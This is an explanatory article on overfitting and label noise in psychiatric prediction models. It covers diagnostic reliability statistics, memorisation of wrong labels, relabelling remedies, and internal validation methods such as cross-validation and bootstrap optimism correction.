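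Most clinical prediction models give each patient a single estimate without indicating how much it might have differed with other training data, so a clinician cannot tell whether it is stable. In one analysis of seriously ill hospital patients, *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that 58% of a standard model's predictions differed significantly from the median of 200 models refitted to resampled data.

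## What happens when the diagnoses used for training are unreliable?

Psychiatric labels depend on clinicians' judgment and some are wrong, although the calculations so far have treated every recorded outcome as correct. A model can fit these errors, known as label noise, during training. Researchers then test its predictions against labels that are also partly wrong.

### How often clinicians agree

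Two clinicians will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose that each of them sees the same 100 patients and diagnoses depression in 30. If they handed out those diagnoses at random, they would both say yes to about 9 patients and both say no to about 49, and so agree on 58. Suppose that they actually agree on 70, with 15 joint diagnoses of depression and 55 joint decisions against it. Kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

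kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two clinicians can agree on 70% of patients even when only half of the patients whom one calls depressed get the same diagnosis from the other.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the criteria for the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The table gives some of the results for adults.

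| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Kappa at individual centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.13 to 0.42 |
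| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | one centre only |

Diagnostic reliability can differ between centres, which matters when researchers pool data. A bipolar label was much more informative at the Mayo Clinic, where kappa was 0.73, than at the University of Texas at San Antonio, where it was 0.27.

Clinicians' error does not explain all of this disagreement. David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the manual, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so some patients may have changed between the two interviews. Such changes can still leave a model with mismatched training data if its predictors and labels were collected on different days.

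Earlier trials had found much higher agreement, including a kappa of 0.81 for schizophrenia in the field trials for the manual's third edition, published in 1980. But for a third of the patients in those trials, both clinicians rated the same interview, and many diagnoses had fewer than six patients. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence that diagnosis has become less reliable since then, and may just be more accurate.

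In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) used written cases so that differences in interviewing could not cause disagreement. They recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works when many raters each judge only a few cases, was 0.48. Neither seniority nor years of experience made a significant difference.

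The doctors matched the reference diagnosis, which a group of experts had agreed on beforehand, 66% of the time. This average depends heavily on the choice of cases. Between 88% and 94% matched it on the cases of bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, but only 37% to 54% did so on the three cases of schizophrenia.

Doctors who got the diagnosis wrong also often chose the same wrong diagnosis. In one schizophrenia case, 41% of doctors diagnosed OCD and 37% schizophrenia. In another, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that doctors often fixed on a striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. They also think agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice than in their study, where every doctor had identical information. That seems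 plausible, although doctors with real patients can ask further questions, which could improve agreement.

### How a flexible model absorbs wrong labels

Random errors are the simpler case. Suppose a set of predictors perfectly separates people with a disorder from people without it, so that a patient's closest matches in the training data always share that patient's true condition. Suppose also that 20% of the training labels are flipped at random.

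A one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new patient the label of the most similar training patient. Since 20% of the training labels are wrong, the rule misclassifies about 20% of new patients, even though the predictors contain enough information to classify every patient correctly. A rule that uses the majority label among the 15 most similar training patients is wrong only if at least eight of those labels are wrong, which happens about 4 times in 1,000.

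| Rule | Match with the training labels | Match with equally noisy labels in new patients | Match with new patients' true condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the closest patient | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Vote of the 15 closest | 80% | 80% | 99.6% |

Copying the closest match's diagnosis gets a perfect score on the training data because each training patient's closest match is that same patient. The vote contradicts a fifth of the training labels, and almost all of the labels it contradicts are wrong. A developer who chose the rule that best fit the training data would therefore choose copying, which is the worse rule. The vote still scores higher when both rules are tested on new patients with noisy labels, but those labels make its score mediocre even though the rule is almost perfect.

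Voting works here because most of the labels around any patient are right. At an error rate of 40%, a vote among 15 neighbours is right only 79% of the time, and it takes about 100 neighbours to get back to 98%. A psychiatric study with 300 patients doesn't have 100 close matches for anyone. Its classes also overlap, so a larger vote includes patients who really differ from the new one. Enlarging the vote therefore reduces variance but adds bias, as described earlier, and label noise worsens this trade-off.

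Label errors also harm simple models, though less visibly. Suppose that 60% of patients with a short illness remit, compared with 40% of those with a long one. If 20% of the outcome labels are wrong at random, the recorded rates are 56% and 44%, and the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. A study then needs nearly three times as many patients to estimate the difference with the same relative precision. Chance differences between groups do not shrink, so the real predictor is harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones. Label noise therefore increases overfitting, much as a smaller dataset would.

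### Networks that memorise random labels

Neural networks can memorize even completely random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that replaced all the labels in a set of photographs from ten categories with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters still matched 100% of the training labels, but it got only about 10% right on new pictures, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also matched 100% of the training labels but got about 86% right on new pictures, so its training score was the same whether or not it had learned to recognize the categories.

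Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, which is closer to a clinical dataset. The networks again fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. The networks had evidently learned the patterns that remained and memorised the exceptions. Standard measures against overfitting did not reliably prevent memorisation. With some of them in use, a larger network still fitted about 90% of random labels on a set of more than a million images.

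Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks tend to learn simple patterns before memorising. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) saw the same progression in several networks trained on partly corrupted labels. Accuracy on true labels rose early, peaked, and then fell as the networks went on to fit the wrong labels.

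Some of the early learning remains. In an earlier paper, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the same two researchers took networks that had memorised wrong labels and classified new images using the activity of their inner layers instead of their final output. In the best cases, this was more than twice as accurate as the networks' own output, but that output's accuracy was low because the researchers had deliberately trained the networks without the usual protections.

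It is uncertain how much of this carries over to psychiatry. A photograph of a ship contains overwhelming evidence that it shows a ship, so the true pattern is far easier to learn than any exception. Psychiatric predictors often have small effects, so a real pattern may be no easier to learn than a run of wrong labels, and the early peak may be low or hard to find. A perfect fit to noisy labels also does not always ruin a model. Some very large models still predict well on new data after such a fit, which researchers call benign overfitting.

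### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels in the test data lower a model's score even if the model has learned nothing wrong. Take a diagnosis that half of the patients have. Let acc0 be the model's true accuracy, and let e be the share of test labels that are wrong, with the model and the labels making their mistakes independently. A prediction matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with two options two wrong answers are the same answer:

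measured accuracy = acc0 × (1 − e) + (1 − acc0) × e

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, express this in terms of kappa. They take the share of wrong labels to be (1 − kappa)/2, which gives

measured accuracy = kappa × acc0 + (1 − kappa)/2

For depression, with a kappa of 0.28, a model that is truly right about 90% of patients would appear to be right about 61%.

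This step is correct if kappa measures the agreement between the labels and the truth. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the classes are balanced, the labels match the truth with probability 1 − e and chance agreement is one half, so kappa is 1 − 2e. Rearranging gives e = (1 − kappa)/2, as in the formula.

But the field trials could not compare anyone with the truth. They compared two clinicians, both of whom could be wrong. If each errs independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − e)² + e². The kappa between them is then

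kappa between clinicians = 2 × [(1 − e)² + e²] − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

So 1 − 2e is the square root of the published kappa, and the formula becomes

measured accuracy = √kappa × acc0 + (1 − √kappa)/2

When two clinicians both make mistakes, they disagree with each other more often than either is wrong, so using their kappa directly overestimates the number of wrong labels. For depression, kappa gives an estimate of 36% wrong labels, while its square root gives 24%. The table shows the effect of each estimate for a model with a true accuracy of 90%.

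| Diagnosis | Field-trial kappa | Measured accuracy if kappa compares labels with the truth | Measured accuracy if kappa compares two equally fallible clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 72% | 80% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 68% | 77% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 61% | 71% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 58% | 68% |

The right-hand column suits the field trials better, but its figures are still only a guide. Most of these diagnoses were each present in far fewer than half of the trial patients. Clinicians may also make the same mistakes, as the doctors who diagnosed OCD in the schizophrenia case did. Shared mistakes raise the kappa between clinicians without making the labels more accurate, so the share of wrong labels could be larger than the square root implies. Schnack and Kahn add that experts may mislabel mainly the difficult cases. If a model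 gets the same cases wrong in the same direction, its measured accuracy will be higher than the formula predicts.

Even a perfect model of depression would score only about 76% against labels of this quality. If a study reports 90%, its labels may be much better than routine ones, perhaps because the researchers compared severely ill patients with healthy volunteers and left out the doubtful cases in between. Alternatively, the test set may have been small and the score high by chance, or the model may have learned the clinicians' mistakes along with their correct diagnoses. In published attempts to identify schizophrenia from brain scans, accuracy levelled off at around 90% in the smaller studies. Schnack and Kahn thought that imperfect labels probably explained why it went no higher, but they attributed the lower accuracy of larger studies mainly to differences among patients.

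A model that scores low against noisy labels is thus better than it looks, which is the reverse of the inflated estimate described earlier. Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. With a kappa of 0.28 between clinicians, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models shrinks to about 5 in the test results.

When an outcome is rare, even a small error rate in the diagnoses can substantially lower a model's measured performance. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients truly develop psychosis, and that the records are wrong for 5% of them and 5% of the other patients. About 47 or 48 patients will be correctly recorded as having psychosis and the same number incorrectly, so half of the recorded cases will be false. Although 95% of the labels are right, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of about 0.65.

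### Errors that follow a pattern

Unlike random errors, diagnostic errors that follow a pattern recur in new patients, so a model can learn them. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and its doctors diagnose OCD in the 100 who have schizophrenia with prominent obsessions but diagnose everyone else correctly. A model that learned this error would match all of the clinic's labels and be wrong about those 100 patients. A model that recognised schizophrenia correctly in everyone would match only 90% of the labels, so anyone comparing the two models against these labels would reject it.

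Cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out patients have the same kind of label. Recruiting more patients from the clinic would only teach the model the clinic's diagnostic habit more precisely. Strictly speaking, this is not overfitting as defined here, because the pattern is not an accident of the sample. The model has learned what this clinic calls OCD, so it will keep matching the clinic's diagnoses in new patients.

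A model that has learned one group of doctors' diagnostic habits fails when it is used where doctors diagnose differently. Boberg and colleagues cite the US–UK Diagnostic Project of the 1970s, which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose a mood disorder. A model trained on American labels from that period would have appeared to over-diagnose schizophrenia in London, and comparing the labels alone could not have shown which country was right.

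An experiment from intensive care shows how much a model can depend on who labelled its data. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) asked 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital to rate how ill patients were in the same 60 cases, using six measurements and a five-point scale. They trained a separate random forest on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the lowest was slightly below zero. Differences between the consultants probably explain only part of this disagreement, because 60 cases are very few for a five-category model. Forests trained on different samples of that size would disagree somewhat even if one consultant had rated every case.

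More consistent labels can raise a classifier's scores without necessarily solving the problem of unreliable diagnoses. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) looked for distorted patterns of thinking, such as overgeneralising from one failure, in 2,530 texts that people had written to therapists online. Human annotators had agreed on only about a third of the texts that two of them had labelled. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 label each text five times, and its runs agreed with each other with a kappa of up to 0.78. Classifiers trained and tested on GPT-4's labels scored higher than those trained and tested on the human labels.

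But that result would be expected whether GPT-4's labels were right or wrong, because any consistent rule is easier to learn than an inconsistent one. When Sharma and colleagues asked experts to compare the two sets of labels, the experts showed no clear preference. Five runs of one model also share any misconceptions the model has, so they are not five independent raters. The square-root formula would convert a kappa of 0.78 to an error rate of about 6%, but it assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't here.

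### Noise in symptom scores

Many models predict a score instead of a diagnosis, and scores are noisy too. Researchers measure this noise with test–retest reliability, the extent to which people keep their relative positions when they retake the test. A reliability of 1 means that those positions do not change.

Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added random noise to reliable measures and tested how well brain scans could still predict them. In a dataset of 550 adults, a model accounted for 23% of the variation in a cognitive test score with a reliability of about 0.9. When added noise reduced the reliability to about 0.6, the figure fell to 12%. Predictability also fell by about half for vocabulary-type knowledge and grip strength. The participants and their brain scans stayed the same, so the noise alone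 caused the loss.

A reliability of 0.6 is not unusual. Gell and colleagues estimated reliability for 36 assessments in one large study of young adults and 17 in the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and found medians of 0.63 and 0.54. In both datasets, the more reliable measures were easier to predict. This correlation alone would be weak evidence that reliability improves prediction, because reliable measures such as grip strength and general cognition might be more closely related to the brain than the others are. But it is consistent with the experiments that added noise.

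More participants only partly made up for poor measurement. When Gell and colleagues predicted age in the UK Biobank, models trained on 652 people with a target measured at a reliability of 0.81 were about as accurate as models trained on the full training sample of 4,450 with a reliability of 0.49. The advantage was smaller for grip strength, which is more weakly related to the scans, and the more reliable dataset had to be at least half the size of the noisier one to match its accuracy.

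Noise also makes a single result less trustworthy. With grip strength at a reliability of 0.46, the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different draws of noise. The model explained 12% of the variation in grip strength in the best draw, and in the worst it did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. A team with one dataset sees only one draw, and depending on which it is, could conclude either that brain scans predict grip strength or that they don't.

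These were cognitive and physical measures in general research samples, so the exact losses may differ for a depression scale. But a symptom rating that depends on how the patient's week went and how generously the interviewer scores can have the same problem.

### Asking more raters and measuring better

One remedy is to have several clinicians diagnose each patient and use the majority diagnosis as the label. If each clinician is wrong about 24% of the time, independently of the others, the majority diagnosis is wrong about 14% of the time with three clinicians and about 9% with five. A depression model with a true accuracy of 90% would have a measured accuracy of 79% against the labels from three clinicians, compared with 71% against the labels from one.

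The gain from polling several clinicians depends on their making different mistakes. In the schizophrenia case that 41% of doctors called OCD, polling more doctors would only have entrenched the wrong diagnosis. In the intensive-care experiment, Sylolypavan and colleagues found that a simple majority vote of the 11 consultants consistently led to suboptimal models. In most cases, they got the best results by leaving out consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to reproduce, then taking a consensus of the rest. They judged the results by whether patients died in intensive care or were discharged alive. This measured more than consistency, but few psychiatric datasets offer an outcome that clear.

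Structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a script, improve agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through the same interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder, far above the field-trial figures, though the small sample makes the margins of error wide. Weiyi Xie of McMaster University and colleagues pooled 46 studies with 8,146 participants in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* and found a slightly lower overall kappa of 0.69, with large differences between studies. HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) presented this figure as lower than psychiatrists had assumed.

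If the errors were independent, a kappa of 0.69 would raise the measured accuracy of the 90% model to about 83%. But an interview script can also lead two interviewers to make the same mistake. Regier and colleagues point out that two doctors can reliably agree on whether a patient has a fever, but that doesn't mean everyone with a fever has the same disease.

Averaging repeated measurements is an easy and effective way to make symptom scores more reliable. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.75, according to a standard formula from psychological testing. Averaging ratings taken a week or two apart would also smooth out some of the fluctuation that Kupfer described, but it would blur real changes in the patient's condition.

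### Training around the noise, and relabelling

Other remedies change the training rather than the labels. Since networks tend to learn the true pattern before the exceptions, a developer can stop training near the early peak in accuracy. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each passes the other only the examples it fits easily, because wrong labels are thought to be hard to fit. Early-learning regularisation adds a term to the training objective that keeps a network close to what it learned at the start. Ketha and Ramaswamy describe these as ways to improve accuracy when labels are corrupted.

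Co-teaching and early stopping handle random diagnostic errors much better than patterned ones. If a clinic always diagnoses schizophrenia with obsessions as OCD, a model can easily fit those labels, so co-teaching will keep them. It may instead drop a correctly diagnosed patient whose illness is unusual. Early stopping also requires some labels that the developer can trust. Without them, the developer will stop training when the model best matches the noisy labels, not the correct diagnoses.

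Hedderich and Eickhoff (2020), in *Machine learning for psychiatry*, argue that training methods that tolerate wrong labels may suit psychiatry better than methods that minimise cross-validated error, because a perfect match with clinical diagnoses may not be desirable. They also propose that clinicians re-examine the cases the model appears to get wrong. If a model classifies a healthy volunteer as depressed, a second look might reveal a technical fault or mild symptoms that the first assessment missed. The proposal is sensible, but they don't report testing it. Reviewing only the disagreements would also miss every patient for whom the model reproduces a wrong label.

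Relabelling goes further by replacing doubtful labels before training. The most direct evidence comes from *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, in which Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect dementia and mild cognitive impairment from recorded speech. Of the 720 training participants, 684 were recruited outside clinics, through websites, social media and similar routes. These volunteers reported their own diagnoses, and 140 people had no confirmed diagnosis.

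The researchers assigned new labels from tests of memory, attention and executive function (planning and mental control). In the version that worked best, they labeled people as mildly impaired if their memory score was at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for healthy participants, and as having dementia if it was at least 2.5 below. They also used scores from a standard cognitive screening test where available. They tested the models on 150 other people whose diagnoses had been confirmed in a clinic.

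The new labels raised the F1 score for telling impaired from healthy people by an average of 0.083 across the speech tasks. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The largest gain on a single task was from 0.70 to 0.83. In three outside datasets, the gains were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09.

The design avoids the circularity of the GPT-4 study because the test labels came from clinicians rather than the relabelling rule. However, Pahar and colleagues tried nine relabelling rules with several speech tasks and language models, so the jump from 0.70 to 0.83 is the best of many results on the same 150 people, and the average is a fairer guide. One of the outside datasets had only 48 people, so a gain of 0.05 there is two or three people. Relabelling also made the 140 people without a diagnosis usable for training, so some of the improvement may have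 come from the extra data.

The rule for assigning new labels mattered a great deal. When the researchers took their cut-offs for attention from an earlier study instead of their own participants, the new labels were worse than the self-reports, and the F1 score fell by 0.03 in the main test and by about 0.10 in each of the outside datasets. Memory scores worked because poor memory is close to what a diagnosis of dementia means, and because people's scores were similar whether they were recruited through a clinic or a website. Depression and schizophrenia have no comparable test, so relabelling those diagnoses would require another interview or questionnaire, which would have its own errors.

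## How can overfitting be measured before the model meets new patients?

Apparent performance cannot show how much a model has overfitted, because developers score the model on the same outcomes they used to fit its coefficients. Internal validation addresses this by keeping some patients out of training or by simulating the drawing of new samples. Of the 22 recent mental health studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, nine used cross-validation, seven split the data once, and five described no test on separate patients.

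### Splitting the data once

In a random split, developers fit the model to perhaps 70% of the patients and measure its performance in the other 30%. Splitting an antipsychotic trial with 300 patients and 120 remissions this way would leave 210 patients for training and 90 for testing, about 36 of whom remitted.

Splitting 300 patients into 210 for training and 90 for testing leaves both sets too small. A model trained on 210 patients overfits more than one trained on all 300, and 90 patients give only a rough estimate of its performance. If the model's true AUC were 0.70, the test could easily give a value anywhere from 0.59 to 0.81.

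Collins and colleagues demonstrated the problem with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a regression with four real predictors of death and ten noise variables. The same model built on the full data had a c-index of 0.815. In the smallest samples, the apparent c-index ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the test-set values from a 70/30 split were too low on average and widely scattered. A 90/10 split scattered them further. In very large samples, the split estimated the c-index accurately, but so did apparent performance, so Collins and colleagues consider splitting unhelpful in both small and very large samples. Their argument about very large samples applies to a regression with 14 predictors, but a random forest can match its training data closely however many patients there are, so its apparent performance may stay misleading.

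### Rotating the test set

Cross-validation uses every patient for both fitting and testing. In the ten-fold version, developers divide the 300 patients at random into ten groups, or folds, of 30. They fit a model to nine folds, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. They average the ten results to estimate performance in new patients, then discard the ten temporary models and fit the final one to all 300 patients.

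The estimate therefore describes models trained on 270 patients and tends to slightly understate the final model's performance. It also depends on how the patients happened to be divided into folds. Repeated cross-validation reduces this dependence by averaging results over several divisions, usually 10 to 30 according to *Estimating misclassification error*. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on pregnancy data. Single splits and unrepeated cross-validation gave C statistics that were biased or less accurate than those from other methods, while repeated cross-validation was unbiased.

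Repeating cross-validation with new random splits averages out the effect of any one split, but the results still depend on which patients enrolled in the trial. Any two of the ten training sets share 240 of their 270 patients, so the ten results are not independent. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn against treating the spread between these results as a confidence interval. They also stress that all records from one person belong in the same fold.

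Leave-one-out cross-validation uses 300 folds of one patient each. Every model trains on 299 patients, which almost eliminates the pessimism, but the method biases the estimated AUC downward. For example, a model with no predictors gives every patient the average remission rate in its training data, so its true AUC is 0.5. When the held-out patient is a remitter, 119 of the remaining 299 patients remitted and the prediction is 39.8%. When the held-out patient is a non-remitter, the prediction is 120 out of 299, or 40.1%. Every remitter gets a lower prediction than every non-remitter, so the estimated AUC is zero. Adding real predictors reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Smith and colleagues avoided it by leaving out one patient with the outcome and one without, checking whether the model ranked the two correctly, and repeating this for other pairs. This worked as well as repeated cross-validation,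 but using every such pair in our trial would require fitting 21,600 models.

### Repeating every choice in every fold

Cross-validation gives an honest estimate only if the held-out patients have no influence on the model, including on the choice of predictors.

Suppose each of 100 patients has a 50% chance of remitting, and a team has 200 yes-or-no predictors unrelated to remission, such as whether a patient was born on an even date. Each predictor can serve as a rule that predicts remission for everyone with a "yes", or for everyone with a "no" if that fits better. A typical rule is correct about half the time, but on average the best of the 200 will be correct for about 65 of the 100 patients.

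Suppose a team uses all 100 patients to select the best of 200 predictors, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a model containing only that predictor. The predictor also fits the 90 training patients in each fold well, so every fold produces the same rule. That rule classifies 65 of the 100 patients correctly, so the cross-validated accuracy is 65%, the same as the apparent accuracy, although the true accuracy is 50%. If the team instead searches all 200 predictors again within each set of 90 patients, different folds may select different predictors, and on average they classify about half of the held-out patients correctly.

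The same applies to tuning, the choice of settings such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty. Developers often try many settings, keep the one with the best cross-validated result, and report that result as the model's performance. Suppose k settings are all equally good, and each estimated error is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest of them is too low is

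1 − (1/2)^k

which is 99.9% for ten settings. Estimates from the same patients are correlated, so the real chance is somewhat smaller.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured how much cross-validation underestimates a classifier's error when it is also used to tune the classifier. Each simulated dataset had 40 people with 6,000 measurements each, all unrelated to the two groups the classifier was meant to distinguish. When one setting was tuned by ten-fold cross-validation, the best value had an average cross-validated error of 37.8%, although the error on new cases was 50%. The cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets, so a team would have reported an accuracy above 70% from pure noise. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that this optimism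 can be significant when analysts try many configurations on samples of less than a few hundred, as happens in much of psychiatry.

Nested cross-validation solves the problem with one loop inside another:

1. Set aside one outer fold, for example 30 of the 300 patients.
2. Run a complete cross-validation within the other 270 for every candidate setting, including any selection of predictors, and choose the best setting.
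3. Fit a model with that setting to the 270 patients and test it on the 30.
4. Repeat with each outer fold and average the results.

The best settings may differ between outer folds, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including tuning. To get the final model, the developers run the procedure once more on all 300 patients. The drawback is computing time, since ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 candidate settings require 10 × (10 × 20 + 1), or 2,010, model fits.

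In Varma and Simon's noise data, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, a cautious overestimate that was much closer to the true 50%. Their outer loop left out one person at a time, so the excess may come from the flaw described above, which biases each model slightly against the person it has to classify. Varma and Simon attributed the excess to training on 39 people instead of 40, but this is less likely because the true error on pure noise is 50% at any sample size.

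### Estimating optimism with the bootstrap

Bootstrap optimism correction takes a different route. It starts with the apparent performance of a model fitted to all the patients, estimates how inflated that figure is, and subtracts the difference. Developers rebuild the model on resamples of their own patients, as in the stability check described earlier. They measure each rebuilt model twice, in its resample and in the original data, and take the difference as one estimate of optimism. After doing this several hundred times (Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500), they average the differences:

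AUC_corrected = AUC(m₀, s₀) − (1/B) × Σ [AUC(m_b, s_b) − AUC(m_b, s₀)]

Here AUC(m, s) is the AUC of model m in sample s, m₀ is the original model, s₀ is the original data, m_b is the model built on resample s_b, and B is the number of resamples. The reasoning is that a resample differs from the original data in much the same way as the original data differ from the population, so the drop in AUC when m_b is moved from its resample to the original data should resemble the drop when m₀ is applied to new patients.

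Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, give an example with 2,188 heart-attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with eight predictors had an apparent c-index of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. After bootstrap correction for optimism, the values were 0.810 and 0.811, so almost all of the improvement from the nine extra predictors seems to have been optimism.

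They then simulated data with known properties, built regression models in seven ways, and tested each model on 500,000 simulated new patients. The corrected c-index was accurate with about ten or more events per variable. It was too high by 0.03 to 0.04 with three to five events per variable and an outcome that half of the patients had (48 to 80 people for eight predictors). That error was still much smaller than the error in the apparent c-index of an ordinary logistic regression, which was too high by 0.14 at three events per variable. The bootstrap became a standard recommendation for clinical prediction models because of this record and because it trains on full-sized samples, although most of the evidence came from regression.

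### A test on 9.6 million mental health visits

In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on suicide prediction and then checked them against later data. They used records of outpatient mental health visits by people aged 13 or older in seven American health systems. The development data covered 9,610,318 visits from 2009 to 2014, of which 2,318 were followed by suicide within 90 days. One death could count for several visits. The later data covered 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017, of which 710 were followed by suicide.

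The models were random forests with more than a hundred predictors, including diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. The researchers trained one forest on visits from a random half of the people and tested it on visits from the other half. They trained another on all the development visits and estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation and by bootstrap correction with 500 resamples. They then applied both forests to the later visits. The table shows the AUC, and the sensitivity at a cut-off that flagged the 10% of development visits with the highest predicted risk.

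| Method | Expected AUC (95% interval) | Later AUC (95% interval) | Expected sensitivity | Later sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out half | 0.846 (0.817 to 0.870) | 0.814 (0.771 to 0.851) | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Cross-validation, all visits | 0.832 (0.812 to 0.851) | 0.811 (0.768 to 0.849) | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Bootstrap correction, all visits | 0.878 (0.861 to 0.890) | 0.811 (0.768 to 0.849) | 63.2% | 53.0% |

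Cross-validation came closest. The bootstrap estimate was too high by 0.07, and a health system that trusted it would have expected to flag 63% of the visits followed by suicide instead of 53%. The researchers would also have compared the bootstrap's 0.878 with the other forest's 0.846 and concluded that training on all the visits worked better, when the two forests did equally well later.

The methods also overestimated how often suicide would follow a flagged visit. For the forest trained on all visits, the bootstrap predicted a rate of 15.2 and cross-validation predicted 12.0, but the rate in the later visits was 9.1. Coley and colleagues give these rates per 100,000 visits, but that would put the flagged visits below the average for all visits, which was 19 per 100,000. The numbers fit the rest of the study only as rates per 10,000, which makes 9.1 about one suicide for every 1,100 flagged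 visits. Part of the overestimate is not due to overfitting, because the suicide rate was higher in the development period, at 24 per 100,000 visits.

The later visits also more often had the questionnaire on record from the previous year (43%, compared with 13% of the earlier visits). Some of the fall from 0.83 to 0.81 could therefore reflect different patients and practices, and with only 710 later events, it could also be chance. Another small part may come from tuning, since the cross-validation reused the folds from which the forest's settings had been chosen. None of this explains the bootstrap's error, because the bootstrap and cross-validation estimated the performance of the same forest from the same visits, and their estimates differed by 0.046.

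### Why resampling can miss memorisation

A bootstrap resample draws n patients with replacement from the original n, so each draw has a 1/n chance of picking a particular patient. The chance of never picking that patient is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so each resample contains about 63% of the original patients. When developers train a model on a resample and test it on the original data, most of the test patients were also in the training data.

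Bootstrap correction can greatly underestimate optimism, as it does for the previous section's rule that copies the diagnosis of the most similar training patient. Suppose the outcome is pure chance and half of the patients have it. The rule is correct for every patient it was trained on but only about half of new ones, so its real optimism is 50 percentage points. When the rule is trained on a bootstrap resample and tested on the original data, it is correct for the 63.2% of patients who are also in the resample and about half of the remaining 36.8%, which makes 81.6%. The estimated optimism is therefore only 18.4 points, and the corrected accuracy is 81.6% instead of about 50%.

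Random forests with deep trees behave somewhat like this. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports a forest with an apparent AUC of 1.000. Subtracting the estimated optimism of 0.011 gave a corrected AUC of 0.989, but repeated cross-validation gave 0.950. The paper gives the same explanation and relies on its held-out test set instead.

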